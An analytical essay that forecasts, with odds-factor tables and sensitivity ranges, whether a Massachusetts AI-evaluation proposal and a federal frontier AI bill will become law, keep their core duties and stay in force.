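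Suppose that 60% of enacted bills and 30% of failed bills have a friendly governor, so that having one doubles a bill's odds of enactment. Suppose the same percentages hold for weak opposition. Multiplying the two factors quadruples the odds, which raises the chance of enactment from a 20% base rate to 50%.

Now suppose that opponents usually give up when the governor is friendly. Among bills with a friendly governor, opposition is weak for 80% of those that pass and 70% of those that fail. Weak opposition then multiplies the odds of enactment by only 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14. The combined factor is about 2.3, which gives a 36% chance of enactment. Treating the two facts as independent would overstate that chance by 14 percentage points.

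Many facts about frontier bills overlap, such as lighter duties and less vocal opposition from developers. It is safer to assign one factor to each overlapping group, or to judge how surprising each new fact would be given those already counted.

Knowing how past bills turned out can also bias an estimate. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could forecast which AI bills would pass. One version of the test gave the models only the bills' titles, because the prepared summaries revealed the outcome for most US bills. People who choose predictive factors after reading about SB 53's success have the same problem. *GPS-Bench* also found that telling the models about relevant earlier events improved their predictions of passage, which gives some support for using precedents.

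### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts Senate's plan for independent evaluations is well past the stage where most AI bills fail, but it still has to get through negotiations with the House by January 5, 2027. The Massachusetts Legislature's page for *Senate No. 2630* (2025) shows that a specialist technology committee approved an earlier version in October 2025. That approval shouldn't get its own factor, because Senate passage already covers it. If about one in six failed bills passes its first chamber, Senate passage has a factor of 6.

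| Evidence | Factor (judgment) | Odds | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for state AI bills | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The Senate passed it | 6 | 1.50 | 60% |
| The House passed its bill without it | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| No agreement about a month before the deadline | 0.6 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Anthropic supports it while OpenAI and Google object | 1.2 | 0.54 | 35% |
| The governor left AI safeguards out of her plan | 0.8 | 0.43 | 30% |

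The House's position isn't entirely clear, but a representative proposed a frontier AI transparency law in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, so the idea has some support there. The July 31 deadline is also less strict than it used to be, because new rules let legislators hold formal votes on negotiated bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

Governor Maura Healey called for federal AI rules in September, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). This hardly changes the estimate, because it could mean either that she is worried enough to accept state safeguards or that she would prefer to leave the subject to Congress.

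A second method gives a similar answer. If the larger bill has a 70% chance of passing in time, the AI section has a 50% chance of being in it, and Healey has a 90% chance of accepting the section, the overall chance is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 32%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both methods rely on the same facts and similar guesswork. Starting from the IAPP tracker's 11% would lower the first estimate to 17%, and doubling one of the factors would raise it to 46%. A range of 15% to 45% seems fair.

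The core duty in the Massachusetts bill is independent evaluation of catastrophic risk. The duty counts as kept if evaluators still judge the danger for themselves and developers can't opt out, even if reviews happen less often than every 120 days. The chance that it survives in an enacted law is perhaps 30% to 50%, because OpenAI opposes the reviews and only one of the three enacted frontier laws, the Illinois one, requires yearly outside checks. Negotiators who want a deal could easily replace the reviews with the Illinois audit.

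An enacted law would then face three main threats over the next two years. Suppose it has an 80% chance of avoiding federal preemption, a 92% chance of avoiding a court order that suspends it, and a 90% chance that the legislature does not amend or repeal it. Multiplying these gives a 66% chance that it survives all three. The constitutional argument that Perault and Ramaswamy made against other state proposals is one reason not to set the risk from courts at zero.

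### A frontier bill in the next Congress

Unfinished federal bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The estimate below is the chance that such a bill becomes law by January 2029, either on its own or with its main provisions included in a larger bill.

The 2026 midterms have made a new AI safety bill more likely. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Democrats will also control committees and the calendar, as *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) points out. This control matters because leaders have been the obstacle. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026,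 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Trahan, 2026) announced an effort to get House leaders to act on the bills.

A strict bill would still be short of votes. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thought Trump might reconsider on AI because it has support in both parties.

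| Evidence | Factor (judgment) | Odds | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for AI bills in Congress | | 0.02 | 2% |
| A serious proposal with sponsors from both parties and some industry support | 6 | 0.12 | 11% |
| The new majority wants to pass AI bills | 2.5 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Adjustment for passing inside a larger bill | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| The president prefers light regulation | 0.6 | 0.27 | 21% |

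The factor of 6 for being a serious proposal affects the estimate most and is also the least certain. The estimate falls to 12% if the factor is 3 and rises to 35% if it is 12. The case for a high factor is that most of the 150 bills in the Congress study had no realistic path to passage. The FRONTIER Act started with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), and Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* collected endorsements for it within a week.

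A lower factor may be warranted because agreement has been fragile. The FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft that House Democrats rejected within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Preemption is still the hardest problem, because companies want it and many Democrats don't.

In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, policy changed within two years on 30 of the 98 issues, or 31%. As a rough check, that rate makes an estimate of 21% at least plausible for a serious bill on a prominent issue with a skeptical president.

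Competing bills make this bill's chances harder to estimate. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many AI bills in January, and advocates have named others they want, such as an AI Kill Switch Act. More bills make it more likely that Congress passes something on AI, but not necessarily this bill, because leaders could pass a narrow incident-reporting law and move on to another subject.

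If a frontier bill passes, its core duties (published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits) have a better chance of surviving than the Massachusetts evaluations, perhaps 50% to 70%. Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for a federal law without audits, but they may need to offer concessions to win Republican votes and the president's signature. The audit duty would also count as lost if the bill kept the word "audit" but let evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft would have done.

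A federal law would be hard to repeal, and no other legislature could override it. The larger risk is that the administration postpones deadlines or writes weak rules, as happened with federal reporting on PFAS chemicals.

### The estimates and what would change them

The second and third rows assume that the bill has become law.

| Test | Massachusetts proposal | Federal frontier bill |
|---|---|---|
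| Becomes law | 15–45% | 12–35% |
| Keeps its core duties | 30–50% | 50–70% |
| In force two years after enactment | 55–80% | 75–90% |
| Passes all three tests, using midpoints | About 8% | About 12% |

The estimate in the last row is probably a little high, because a law that keeps strict duties gives companies more reason to challenge it. If survival only requires a signature, the Massachusetts proposal's estimated chance is almost four times as high as it is if the evaluations must also survive and stay in force.

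Several observable events should change these numbers. The new estimates use the same odds calculation where it applies, again with judged factors.

| Event | Estimate it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts negotiators agree on a text with the AI section | Massachusetts enactment | 30% | About 90% |
| They agree on a text without it | Massachusetts enactment | 30% | Close to zero |
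| They have no agreement by December 28 | Massachusetts enactment | 30% | About 15% |
| The agreed text has yearly audits but no independent evaluations | Massachusetts core duties | 40% | Close to zero |
| A court strikes down California's training-data law on free speech grounds | Massachusetts staying in force | 66% | About 55% |
| Congress passes a law that lets states keep stricter rules | Massachusetts staying in force | 66% | About 80% |
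| A committee approves a federal frontier bill by August 2027 | Federal enactment | 21% | About 29% |
| Four Republican senators cosponsor it | Federal enactment | 21% | About 35% |
| Trump says he would sign it | Federal enactment | 21% | About 45% |
| Trump threatens to veto it | Federal enactment | 21% | About 7% |
| The bill lets evaluators certify themselves | Federal core duties | 60% | About 20% |
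| The administration postpones the law's first deadline | Federal staying in force | 83% | About 60% |

The factor in each row applies when only that event has happened. If Trump endorsed a bill and four Republican senators then cosponsored it, multiplying by both factors would count much of the same news twice.

The effect of a serious AI accident would be harder to estimate in advance. Scandals helped pass chemical laws, and an accident that killed people would probably raise the chance of enactment in both places. But it might lead legislators to drop a disclosure bill and write a stricter one, which would face more opposition and need a new estimate.
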